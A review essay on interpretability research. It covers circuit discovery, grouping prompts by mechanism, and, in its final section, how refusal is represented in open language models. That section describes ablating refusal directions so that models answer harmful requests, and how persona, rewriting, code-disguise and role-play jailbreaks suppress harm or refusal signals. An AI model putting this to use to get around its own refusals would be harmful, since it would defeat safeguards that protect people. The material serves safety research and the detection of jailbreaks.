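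Wu and Barez blame noisy gradients and the practice of scoring edges one by one, which doesn't account for how edges work together. Averaging over a dataset dilutes edges that score highly on only a few prompts. Their remedy for single prompts, Best-of-N, finds a circuit for the prompt and for each of up to nine paraphrases, then keeps the one that is most faithful on the original prompt.

To compare the circuits, they adapted the usual faithfulness score f:

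NDF = 1 − min(|1 − f|, 1)

Normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF) penalises a circuit equally for doing better or worse than the full model, and always lies between 0 and 1. A circuit with f = 1.32 scores 0.68, and one with f = 2.15 scores 0. The limited range keeps a few prompts with extreme values of f from dominating an average.

In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Best-of-N found circuits with an average NDF of about 0.6 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. These circuits had 5,000 edges, 1.3% of the total. EAP-IG, run on the original question alone, needed about 200,000 edges to do as well.

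Picking the best of ten attempts inflates the score, since the circuit is chosen and evaluated on the same prompt. But selection alone can't explain the result. When Wu and Barez took the best of ten random circuits on astronomy questions, NDF stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges.

Best-of-N assumes that a prompt and its paraphrases share a mechanism, which is a bigger problem for grouping prompts. In the IOI experiments, the paraphrases were nine other prompts picked at random from the dataset. Best-of-N could therefore select a circuit from a prompt that the model handles differently, because that circuit happens to score well.

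The study offers some evidence of a common core. For one IOI prompt, Wu and Barez compared seven circuits: one from the prompt itself, five from paraphrases, and one from scores averaged over 1,000 prompts. With a limit of 500 edges per circuit, 66 edges appeared in all seven. Another 23 appeared in every circuit except the one from the prompt itself. A clustering method that described this prompt only by its own top edges could wrongly count those 23 omissions as a difference in mechanism.

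### Starting from candidate algorithms

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, grouped inputs by which causal model of the network's computation fits them. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, X + Y + Z, and then wrote several simple causal models of what the network might store at a given layer. In one causal model, the network stores X + Y before adding Z, while in another it still stores Z separately.

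They tested each causal model by swapping information between two sums. Suppose the network is working on 2 + 3 + 4, and the researchers replace the part of its internal state that should hold X + Y with its value from 5 + 1 + 7. If that part really holds X + Y, the answer should change from 9 to 6 + 4 = 10. In layers 5 to 10, no informative causal model predicted the result of every swap. Pîslar and colleagues therefore let different causal models cover different inputs:

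1. For each causal model, try the swap in both directions for every pair of inputs. Score the pair 0, 0.5 or 1 according to how many of the two swaps succeed.
2. Add inputs to a group one at a time, starting with those that have the most successful swaps, for as long as the group's average score meets a chosen threshold.
3. Keep the causal model with the largest group, remove its inputs, and repeat with the rest.
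4. Assign any leftover inputs to a trivial causal model, which makes no claim about the intermediate steps.

A stricter threshold makes the causal models describe their inputs more accurately, but it also leaves more inputs with the trivial model. The procedure is a looser version of one in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which looked for the largest set of inputs in which every swap between every pair succeeds.

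Combining causal models helped most at strict thresholds. On a second task, with 64 logical expressions, no individual causal model covered more than half of the inputs when every swap had to succeed, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When only 80% of swaps had to succeed, the individual causal models covered every input, so combining them did not increase coverage.

The network may use the same algorithm on inputs in different groups. A network that has added X and Y but not yet Z fits both causal models described above, the one that holds X + Y and the one that holds Z. Two inputs could also land in different groups because the network is further along in the computation for one of them at the layer in question. Because the procedure selects the inputs on which each causal model does well, adding candidate models will tend to raise coverage even if some of the successes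 are coincidental.

### How clusters can mislead

Clusters can reflect wording rather than mechanism, as Llama's two kinds of sum probably do. Different words produce different activity in the early layers, which can affect the edge scores even if the later steps are the same. Swapping commas for full stops did not separate the box lists, so not every change of wording has this effect. To tell wording and mechanism apart, researchers can vary the wording independently of the feature they suspect. For example, if ABBA and BABA prompts separate within every template, the template can't be the reason.

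Noise can also create clusters. K-means always returns the number of clusters it is given, and a set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score can include many edges with tiny, unreliable scores. Repeating the clustering on new samples of prompts, and with a second attribution method, would show whether the same kinds of prompt are grouped together each time.

Measuring how well the circuits cover the dataset is a weaker check. Rai and colleagues gave each test prompt the score of its most faithful circuit. Each additional circuit adds another chance of a good match, so the score can rise even if the groups are meaningless. They used it only to confirm that the circuits together explain the prompts.

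Rare mechanisms are easy to miss. GPT-2 small favoured the wrong name on about 0.9% of the IOI prompts that Zhang and colleagues tested, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about nine such prompts. K-means would probably put them in a larger cluster, and the 20 principal components might not capture how they differ. Studies that keep only correct answers would exclude them. One remedy is to look for held-out prompts on which none of the circuits is faithful, write more prompts like them, and cluster again.

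Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign a new prompt to a cluster. The simplest rule is to choose the nearest cluster centre, but this assigns every prompt to a cluster, including a prompt that the model handles in an entirely new way. Choosing the circuit that is most faithful on the new prompt has a similar weakness, since a poor circuit can match the model by luck. Either rule needs a cutoff beyond which the prompt belongs to no known group. Pîslar and colleagues use a trivial causal model for this purpose, but their procedure sorts a complete list of possible inputs (1,000 sums or 64 logical expressions), which nobody could write for ordinary language.

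## Do human task categories match the units of a model's computation?

Most circuit studies start with a task that people defined, such as addition or IOI. Researchers disagree about whether such tasks are the right units for explaining a model, and the evidence suggests that they can be both too broad and too narrow. Clustering can divide a dataset's prompts into smaller groups, but it can't group them with prompts outside the dataset.

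### Four views of what a circuit should explain

The standard approach uses the human task as the unit of analysis. Wang and colleagues looked for the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), and most later studies also looked for one circuit per task. This approach usefully answers the questions people usually ask, such as how a model adds.

Franco and colleagues trace a circuit for each prompt and then group the circuits. Rai and colleagues want each circuit to explain only the prompts that rely on a similar mechanism, even if those prompts are a small part of the task. They still start with a dataset for a human task, but add a step such as DCD-Cluster to divide it.

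Wu and colleagues propose two definitions of a task. The first, which is informal, is a set of prompts that a person could handle with a single algorithm. One circuit should then be enough, so a model that uses a different circuit for each template must contain redundant algorithms. The second is a set of prompts that engage the same circuit. Wu and colleagues admit that there is no principled way yet to tell which templates share a circuit.

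These proposals conflict over whether one task can have several circuits. It can if people define the task, but not if the model's circuits define it, because prompts with different circuits would then belong to different tasks.

### Are separate circuits wasteful?

Wu and colleagues base the charge of redundancy on the idea that intelligence is a form of compression, meaning the ability to find short descriptions of data that allow accurate prediction. On this view, a model that uses several algorithms where one would be enough is less intelligent than it could be.

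A model has to predict all kinds of text, so the most efficient method for one task may not be the most efficient overall. Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 small marks the second name in BABA prompts with a signal that is also strong in computer code and biochemistry. If the model needs this signal anyway, reusing it for one name order may be more efficient than learning a separate method that covers both orders.

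It is also unclear what counts as a single algorithm. "If the prompt has form A, do this; otherwise, do that" is one set of instructions with two branches. Wu and colleagues consider such an algorithm redundant, but whether it is wasteful depends on how much the branches share.

If separate circuits for templates of one task were merely redundant, a sparser model might merge them. The sparse models that Wu and colleagues tested show no clear sign of this, because greater sparsity increased circuit overlap between different tasks as well as between templates of one task.

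Overlap can rise without any merging, because a sparse model has fewer connections. If two circuits each contain 100 edges drawn at random from 1,000, they share about 10, a Jaccard overlap of 0.05. If the edges are drawn from 200, they share about 50, an overlap of 0.33. Wu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that each neuron in a sparse model may serve more unrelated functions. They leave open how much of the increase comes from this and how much from real compression. Running each template's circuit on the other templates would help separate the two.

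### Is the new definition circular?

Researchers usually have to choose a task before they can find a circuit. Wu and colleagues score edges by their effect on a chosen contrast, such as singular versus plural verbs after "The teachers the parent". A researcher studying why the model expects a verb at all would choose a different contrast and probably find a different circuit. Because the circuit depends on the contrast as well as the prompt, it can't define the task independently of the researcher's choice.

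Franco and colleagues' method is less prone to this problem because it needs no corrupted prompt, but its results still depend on an attention threshold.

Starting with a human task is harmless if researchers are willing to revise it. They can find circuits, regroup the prompts by circuit, and repeat. But the new groups depend on the attribution method and on the size of the units. Prompts of one task mostly share heads and MLP blocks but few neurons, so defining a task as a set of prompts with a shared circuit could yield a handful of tasks if the units are heads and blocks, or nearly one per prompt if they are neurons.

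Even with a perfect method, the definition would have a logical problem. "Engages the same circuit" should hold in both directions, but for most of the pairs of variants that Rai and colleagues compared, circuits transferred in only one direction. If the three-person IOI circuit works on two-person prompts but the two-person circuit doesn't work on three-person prompts, the definition doesn't determine whether these are one task or two.

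### Evidence from outside the circuit

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, show a problem with defining categories by measured circuits alone. They used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", followed later by "A B C", and has to produce "D". They changed only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a control that sampled tokens according to their frequency. Three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits.

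The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. Under Wu and colleagues' proposed definition, copying rare words and copying common words would be separate tasks. But edges found for only one band also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues also swapped internal activity between bands and found it interchangeable. Repeated searches within a single band found different circuits too, so the definition could count the same set of prompts as different tasks.

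These tests could have missed a real difference, so Makou and colleagues ran them on small transformers known to contain two mechanisms. Depending on the cue, the model had to follow one of two rules: copy a token from the prompt, or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised list. In six models, ablation confirmed that different groups of components carried out the two rules. The tests then detected a difference in both structure and function.

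The transfer test for copying could not reliably detect advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It also compared edges between whole components, so mechanisms that differ by position or feature could still exist. The signals that vary with name order in GPT-2 small differ in this finer way.

Transfer tests can make different circuits look interchangeable if they keep too many connections. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if any one of them is in the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

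To avoid circular reasoning, researchers need a grouping of prompts that predicts something they didn't use to create it. They can test this by swapping internal activity between prompts, or by removing a part of the model and checking which new prompts it handles worse. A third test would use the model's behaviour. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites work by de Varda and colleagues on whether circuit overlap predicts a model's accuracy on arithmetic in numbers and in words. If a model tended to get prompts with similar circuits all right or all wrong, that would support grouping those prompts, whatever people call the task.

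### One set of parts for several tasks

Human categories can also separate prompts that a model handles in much the same way. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares how GPT-2 Medium performs IOI and a task called Colored Objects. A typical Colored Objects prompt gives a worked example, then describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil.

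The two circuits shared 25 of the 32 attention heads that appeared in either, an overlap of 78%. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy the answer. The circuits differ mainly between these steps, where inhibition heads direct the copying heads away from the repeated name in IOI, whereas three "content gatherer" heads direct them towards the right colour in Colored Objects. When Merullo and colleagues stopped these three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, close to the accuracy of guessing among three colours.

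The inhibition heads were active on Colored Objects too, but they spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads, along with one head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, to attend to the two wrong colours, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The researchers used their knowledge of which colours were wrong, so this figure doesn't measure what the model could do by itself. Changing the inhibition heads also made the copying heads attend less to the wrong colours, as the IOI circuit would predict. This is better evidence than the accuracy, and it shows that the same connection between heads works in both tasks.

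Li and Subramani object that shared components don't prove a shared algorithm, because some components may be necessary for almost everything. They measured this with a specificity gap:

gap = drop on task A when A's circuit is removed − average drop on A when other tasks' circuits are removed

If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and removing any one of the five other circuits lowers it by 55 on average, the gap is 5 points. The reported gaps are averages across six tasks and five models for each of two attribution methods.

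| Units in the circuit | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

At the level of heads and blocks, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing that task's own circuit. This may be partly because the test is crude. The EAP-IG circuits in the Gemma models are nearly all MLP blocks, and removing most of a model's MLP blocks would probably ruin its performance on any task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits were MLP blocks. The other three were heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text.

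Neurons were much more specific, except on IOI, where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Learned features in Gemma 2 2B were about as specific as neurons.

Li and Subramani also compared tasks in pairs and removed only the heads and blocks that belonged to just one of the two circuits. For most tasks, this harmed the other tasks at least as much as the task itself. Of the six human categories, addition came closest to having parts of its own. Removing its exclusive parts eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks.

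The objection applies less strongly to Merullo and colleagues. They counted only attention heads, so MLP blocks that serve every task can't account for the 78%. They also point out that the greater-than circuit shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. But IOI and Colored Objects both require the model to choose one of several words in the prompt and copy it, so the shared heads may carry out only that step. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* has a similar problem. Heads chosen on symbolic prompts also affected answers to prompts in ordinary language, but both kinds of prompt required a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads may only help produce such answers.

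Li and Subramani suggest that such reuse may help the model, because general operations for retrieving and combining information can apply to new situations. If so, it is a mistake to look for a separate circuit for each task, even when every prompt in a task uses the same parts.

### Units taken from the model

Another approach starts with ordinary text instead of a task. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model's abilities consist of indivisible units called quanta. A quantum might retrieve a fact or carry out a simple algorithm. Larger models would do better because they learn more quanta, starting with the most frequently useful.

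To look for quanta, they took 10,000 tokens that a very small Pythia model predicted correctly and confidently. For each token, they calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect that prediction. They reasoned that two predictions made by the same module should depend on the same weights in similar ways, so they grouped tokens whose gradients pointed in similar directions. This method requires no corrupted prompt and no human list of tasks.

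Many of the 400 clusters were coherent. In one, the model continued numerical sequences, even though the next number varied. Most clusters, however, involved predicting the same token each time. Michaud and colleagues say that the examples in these clusters usually also shared a reason for the prediction. They may also have clustered together because predictions of the same token depend on the same output weights, however the model arrives at them.

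The method also puts each token in one cluster, which assumes that a single quantum produced it. Michaud and colleagues call this assumption probably unrealistic. Predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than all at once, which suggests that several quanta contribute to each. They add that abilities may not come in discrete units, and that the clusters identify skills to study but don't explain how the model performs them.

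Several units may contribute to each answer. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) studied how such units combine. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten operations that edit strings of symbols. Given "A B C", "copy" returns the string unchanged, "repeat" returns "A B C A B C", "reverse" returns "C B A", and "echo" returns "A B C C". They found a circuit of individual neurons for each operation, then merged pairs of circuits.

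| Circuit | Accuracy on copy | On repeat | On reverse | On echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 90% | 86% | 12% | 6% |
| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Repeat and reverse merged | 80% | 69% | 10% | 78% |

The repeat circuit can also copy, but the copy circuit scored 0% on repeat, which would make sense if copying were a step within repeating. The merged circuit can echo, which neither original circuit could do, but it has almost lost the ability to reverse.

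The two circuits may supply steps that the model can combine into a third operation. A simpler explanation is that the merged circuit includes more of the neurons the model normally uses for echo, since about half of the smaller circuit in each pairing with echo also belongs to the larger one. Overlap was again a poor guide to function. The circuits for reversing a string and for swapping its first and last symbols had one of the highest overlaps, 0.42, but the swap circuit reversed only 27% of strings correctly and the reverse circuit swapped only 1%.

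The training data also made a match between human categories and the model's units more likely, because every prompt named the operations to perform. Ordinary text rarely labels its tasks this way, so a language model is less likely to divide its computation by human categories.

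## Is refusal one mechanism, and do all jailbreaks defeat it in the same way?

Refusal is another category that people defined. Researchers count it as refusal when a chatbot declines to write malware, to insult a religious group, or to book a flight when it has no access to a booking system. In the open models they have studied, different kinds of refusal seem to share a signal late in the computation, but the model may produce that signal in different ways. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, also seem to interfere with refusal at different points in the computation.

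### One direction for many refusals

The best-known evidence for a single mechanism comes from Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that one direction in the residual stream controls refusal in many open models. Removing this direction made the models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

Most studies compute such a direction as a difference of means. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, give the usual formula, shown here before r is scaled to a length of 1:

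r = mean of h(x) over harmful prompts − mean of h(x) over harmless prompts

Here h(x) is the residual stream for prompt x at a chosen layer and token. For refusal, the token is normally one of the markers that a chat system inserts between the user's message and the model's response. At that point the model has processed the whole request but has not generated any of its response.

Steering adds a multiple of r to the residual stream while the model runs. Ablation removes whatever part of the residual stream lies along r:

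h′ = h − (h · r) r

The harmful prompts often come from AdvBench or similar collections, and the harmless ones from general instruction datasets such as Alpaca. The number of prompts varies widely. Chua and colleagues used 300 of each kind, while *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) used 450. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) used only 32 of each per direction, as in the public code from Arditi and colleagues.

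A difference of means captures everything that differs on average between the two sets, including any difference in topic or phrasing. It also combines all the harmful prompts, as a task-level circuit combines all the prompts of a task. Even if two kinds of harmful request had quite different effects on the residual stream, the formula would still return one direction.

A shared refusal direction also doesn't show that the model computes it the same way each time. One group of components could recognise requests for malware and another requests for insults. If both groups write to the same direction, ablating it would prevent both kinds of refusal. Similarly, in GPT-2 small, name mover head 9.9 copies the answer to IOI prompts in both name orders, although the signals that reach it differ.

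### From the direction to the response

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced the effects of adding or subtracting a refusal direction. They ran each prompt with and without steering, scored the edges with EAP-IG, and averaged the scores over prompts and over the response tokens where the two runs disagreed. In three models, about a tenth of the edges recovered at least 85% of the effect of steering.

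| Model | Edges from the steering layer onwards | Edges in the circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

The circuit begins at the steered layer, because the two runs are identical up to that point. It therefore can't show how the model determines that it should refuse. Because it is a single circuit built from averaged scores, it also can't show whether refusals on different topics depend on different edges.

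Cheng and colleagues also trained two other steering vectors for Gemma and Llama, each with a different method. The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42. Yet their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more, and each circuit largely reproduced the effect of the other vectors. Random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

The 90% figure is higher than the Jaccard overlap would be, because it divides the number of shared edges by the size of the smaller circuit. A 900-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 1,200-edge one scores 100% on this measure, while its Jaccard overlap is 75%. But the swap test doesn't depend on the overlap measure, and it also supports the conclusion that quite different vectors can change refusal through the same later parts of the model.

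Ordinary refusal probably needs more than these parts. When Cheng and colleagues froze every head's attention weights at their unsteered values, the effect of steering fell by only 9% on average. When they froze the content that heads copy, it fell by 64%. So steering mainly changes what the heads copy rather than where they attend. On an ordinary prompt, however, heads presumably have to attend to the harmful part of the request before the model can refuse it, a step the steering circuit largely bypasses. Arditi and colleagues found that one kind of jailbreak redirects attention in heads that contribute to the refusal direction.

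### Refusals of eleven kinds

A model can also have several directions that control refusal. The main evidence is *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025). According to the summary in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), they found multiple independent directions, as well as cones, which are sets of directions made by mixing a few basic ones in positive amounts. They also found that directions at right angles to each other aren't necessarily independent, because later layers can combine them so that changing one alters the effect of the other.

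Joad and colleagues looked for a separate direction for each kind of refusal. They put together 11 sets of prompts that a model might decline for different reasons:

- the request is unsafe or against policy
- the model lacks the ability, or the user treats it as if it had a body
- the request is incomplete or has no definite answer
- the request is harmless but looks harmful, so the model refuses by mistake (over-refusal).

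They computed a direction for each set in Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat. In Gemma, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were nearly at right angles. The safety directions were more similar to each other than to the directions for missing abilities or incomplete requests.

Yet steering along almost any of these directions had a similar effect. Joad and colleagues tested them on 100 prompts the model should refuse and 100 it should not, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each set. In Gemma, every direction raised refusal to at least 92% on both sets. The main exception in the other two models was the direction for incomplete requests, which raised refusal to between 65% and 70% in Llama and barely changed it in Qwen.

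These figures may overstate how alike the directions are. At the strengths reported, a steered model refuses nearly everything, so differences between the directions would be hard to detect. When Joad and colleagues tried weaker steering, the directions for non-safety refusals took effect slightly more gradually.

Ablation revealed larger differences. The table shows the share of refused prompts that each model no longer refused after the researchers removed one direction.

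| Source of the direction | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Over-refusal | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| A mixture of all 11 sets | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

In Gemma, no direction from a single set removed more than 14.1% of refusals, but the direction from the mixture removed 81.1%. The over-refusal direction worked well in Qwen, so mistaken and justified refusals seem to share much of their mechanism in that model.

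An invented example shows how one refusal signal could produce all these results. Suppose two numbers describe the model's state, and later layers produce a refusal if their sum is above 1. Harmless prompts give (0, 0), requests of type A give (3, 1) and requests of type B give (1, 3). The directions for A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.6.

| Change to the model's state | Result | Sum | Does the model refuse? |
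|---|---|---|---|
| Add A's direction (3, 1) to a harmless prompt | (3, 1) | 4 | Yes |
| Add B's direction (1, 3) to a harmless prompt | (1, 3) | 4 | Yes |
| Ablate A's direction on a type B prompt | (−0.8, 2.4) | 1.6 | Yes |
| Ablate the average direction on a type B prompt | (−1, 1) | 0 | No |

Steering with either direction works because both increase the sum. Ablating A's direction on a type B prompt removes only 60% of the sum, which is not enough, while ablating the average removes all of it.

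The mixture's success is good evidence that the 11 directions have something in common. If they were equally strong and all at right angles to each other, ablating their average would remove only one eleventh of each, and the model would probably still refuse most prompts.

One ablation result is hard to interpret. Joad and colleagues say in the text that removing the safety direction made refusal collapse on two safety datasets, while 30% to 50% of refusals remained on non-safety prompts. But their table shows that removing the same direction eliminated at most 14.1% of refusals on the combined test set. Both can be true only if few prompts in that set resemble the ones on which refusal collapsed.

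Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to break the directions down into features. Some features were common to many kinds of refusal, while others, such as those for legal disclaimers or short replies that express confusion, appeared in only one or a few. The shared features may not always do the same job, though, since several seemed to represent harm in one dataset and missing abilities in another.

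### How a model refuses

Most of the directions had similar effects on whether the models refused, but different effects on the wording. One made a model stress that it isn't human, while others led to moral judgments or warnings about the law. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* tested steering on requests for Gemma-2-9B-IT to reveal its system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a chatbot before the conversation begins. Steering could change the wording of a refusal to the kind the model uses for harmful content without stopping the model from refusing.

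Refusals also vary by topic without any steering. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found expressions of solidarity or empathy in 23% of responses about sex-related crimes and 8% of those about hate. A model could still use the same mechanism to decide to refuse on both topics and choose the words afterwards.

However, changes in wording can distort measurements of refusal. Many studies count a response as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". *You Shouldn't Have Asked* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but by early 2026 the figure was 0–4%. Using a list of phrases written for older models could miss most refusals by newer ones. It could also make a steered model look compliant when the model still refuses but no longer apologises. Joad and colleagues avoided this problem by using a trained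 classifier.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model could refuse a request without representing it as harmful, or represent it as harmful and still comply. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) looked for both cases in Llama-2-Chat-7B, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B. It compared the residual stream at the last token of the user's message with the residual stream at the last marker token before the response.

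At each token, they separately averaged the states for harmful prompts the model refused and harmless prompts it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the states for prompts the model handled wrongly.

| Prompt | Closer average at the end of the message | Closer average just before the response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answers | Harmful and refused | Harmless and answered |
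| Harmless, but the model refuses | Harmless and answered | Harmful and refused |

The states group by harmfulness at the end of the message and by the model's decision just before the response. The second result is unsurprising, since the model is about to produce the first word of its answer. The first is more informative, because a model that refuses to explain how to "kill the lights" in a room, for example, may still represent the request as harmless.

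Zhao and colleagues computed a difference of means at each token to get a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Either direction could make models refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the highest refusal rate was 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

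To separate the two directions' effects, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the right answer is "No", which is also a typical way to begin a refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction made models switch to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". This difference suggests that the two directions represent different things.

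*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) later reproduced this only in part. It reports that the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of judgments in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction reversed 23% at first, but none in a stricter test that compared it with a random direction of the same strength. In that test, it even pushed answers towards "safe".

The same study examined what refusal depends on in four models. Interventions linked refusal to harmfulness in OLMo, and the two were correlated in GPT-OSS. In a third model, refusal depended on moral content more broadly, and the evidence for the fourth fitted either explanation. The link between recognising harm and refusing may therefore differ between models.

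### Do categories of harm survive to the final token?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model distinguishes between types of harm when it recognises them but uses much the same signal to refuse them. They computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for each category in a dataset of harmful requests. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction.

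This seems to conflict with the similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 that Joad and colleagues found between refusal directions. But Joad and colleagues included requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities, while Zhao and colleagues compared only types of harm. Joad and colleagues also used just 32 prompts of each kind per direction, and sampling noise would make the directions look less alike.

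The model can still encode the type of harm even when the similarity is 0.89. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a simple linear readout identified ten categories of harm from the residual stream at the last prompt token. On average, it scored a prompt in a given category higher than a prompt outside it 93.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With shuffled labels, this fell to 49.7%.

The model may not use this information to decide whether to refuse. A readout shows that the information is present, but showing that the decision depends on it would require ablation. The information could instead affect the wording of the refusal, which varies by topic.

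### Comparing jailbreaks by their internal effects

If recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, a jailbreak could interfere with either. Zhao and colleagues compared three families of jailbreak: strings of text found by automated search, persuasive rewordings, and templates that surround the request with other text. For each prompt, they calculated a harmfulness score:

Δ = average over layers of [cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)]

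Here h is the residual stream at the end of the user's message, and the two μs are its averages over harmful and harmless prompts. A positive Δ means the prompt is closer to the harmful ones. They calculated a refusal score the same way from the last token before the response.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that persuasion sometimes lowers the harmfulness score below zero, whereas the other jailbreak families mainly lower the refusal score. Their detector, Latent Guard, flags a prompt if its harmfulness score is positive, so the detector's accuracy on successful jailbreaks measures how often the model still represented the prompt as harmful.

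| Model | Searched strings | Persuasion | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

The two Llama models fit the conclusion fairly well, although Llama 3 still represented most persuasion prompts as harmful. Qwen2 doesn't fit, because it represented nearly half of the successful template prompts as harmless but only a quarter of the persuasion prompts. The effect of a jailbreak family can evidently depend on the model.

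The percentages also depend on the detector's threshold. Zhao and colleagues used zero, which they say may not be the best choice. They classified responses by stock phrases, so some jailbreaks may have counted as successful when the model gave a harmless answer to a request that persuasion had made less harmful. In those cases, a low harmfulness score could be accurate.

### Three signatures in one model, fewer in another

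Chua and colleagues repeated the comparison with other jailbreaks in Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how strongly successful jailbreak prompts activated the harmfulness and refusal directions before the response began, and found a different pattern for each of three jailbreak families.

| Type of prompt | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful request | Active | Active |
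| Ordinary harmless request | Inactive | Inactive |
| Persona framing | Active | Suppressed |
| Rewriting the request | Suppressed | Active |
| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

This broadly agrees with Zhao and colleagues. Rewriting, like persuasion, can reduce the harmfulness signal, while a persona, like the templates, can reduce the refusal signal and leave the harmfulness signal intact.

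The result for rewriting is puzzling, though, because the model should refuse if the refusal direction is active. Either the measurement doesn't capture what later layers respond to, or something else outweighs the signal. Chua and colleagues also say that successful attacks in general suppress the refusal direction before the response, which contradicts their result for rewriting.

They say the signatures carry over to Qwen-2.5-7B, but only part of the pattern does. Code-disguised requests again looked much like harmless ones. But persona framing and rewriting both left moderate to high activity along both directions, so these two methods no longer had opposite effects.

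The families differed less once the models began to answer. Chua and colleagues computed new harmfulness and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens of responses. In both models, the responses to persona framing and rewriting looked like other harmful responses along these directions, while code-disguised requests produced weaker activity. A model that has begun to comply may therefore represent its answer as harmful even when it didn't represent the request that way.

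### Role-play with matched requests

A jailbreak prompt differs from a plain request in length, style and format, and any of these could change the measured signals. To control for this, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, wrote a harmless counterpart to each harmful request, with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output. They put both versions in the same role-play text. Subtracting the average state for the harmless versions from the average for the harmful ones removes most of what the role-play text adds to both.

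They compared this contrast with and without role-play:

ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

Here r is the contrast for plain requests and δ is the contrast for the same requests inside the role-play text. As an invented example, suppose that at the words of the request, r is (4, 0) and δ is (3.6, 1). Then ρ = 14.4/16 = 0.9, so 90% of the original contrast remains. If r is also (4, 0) just before the response but δ is (1, 2), then ρ = 4/16 = 0.25. In this example, the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones at the words of the request, but little of that distinction reaches the position just before the response.

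Chowdhury and colleagues found this pattern in three model families, using two sets of harmful requests and four role-play texts of their own. It also appeared with role-play prompts generated by an automated method. Where they could compare the two outcomes, the contrast just before the response was weaker when role-play overcame refusal than when the model still refused.

To test whether the lost signal matters, they added the missing part of the contrast back just before the response, which restored refusal. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of signals alone, because it shows that a change at that point affects what the model does. But the loss may not be the only reason the jailbreak works, since a strong enough refusal signal might also overcome other causes.

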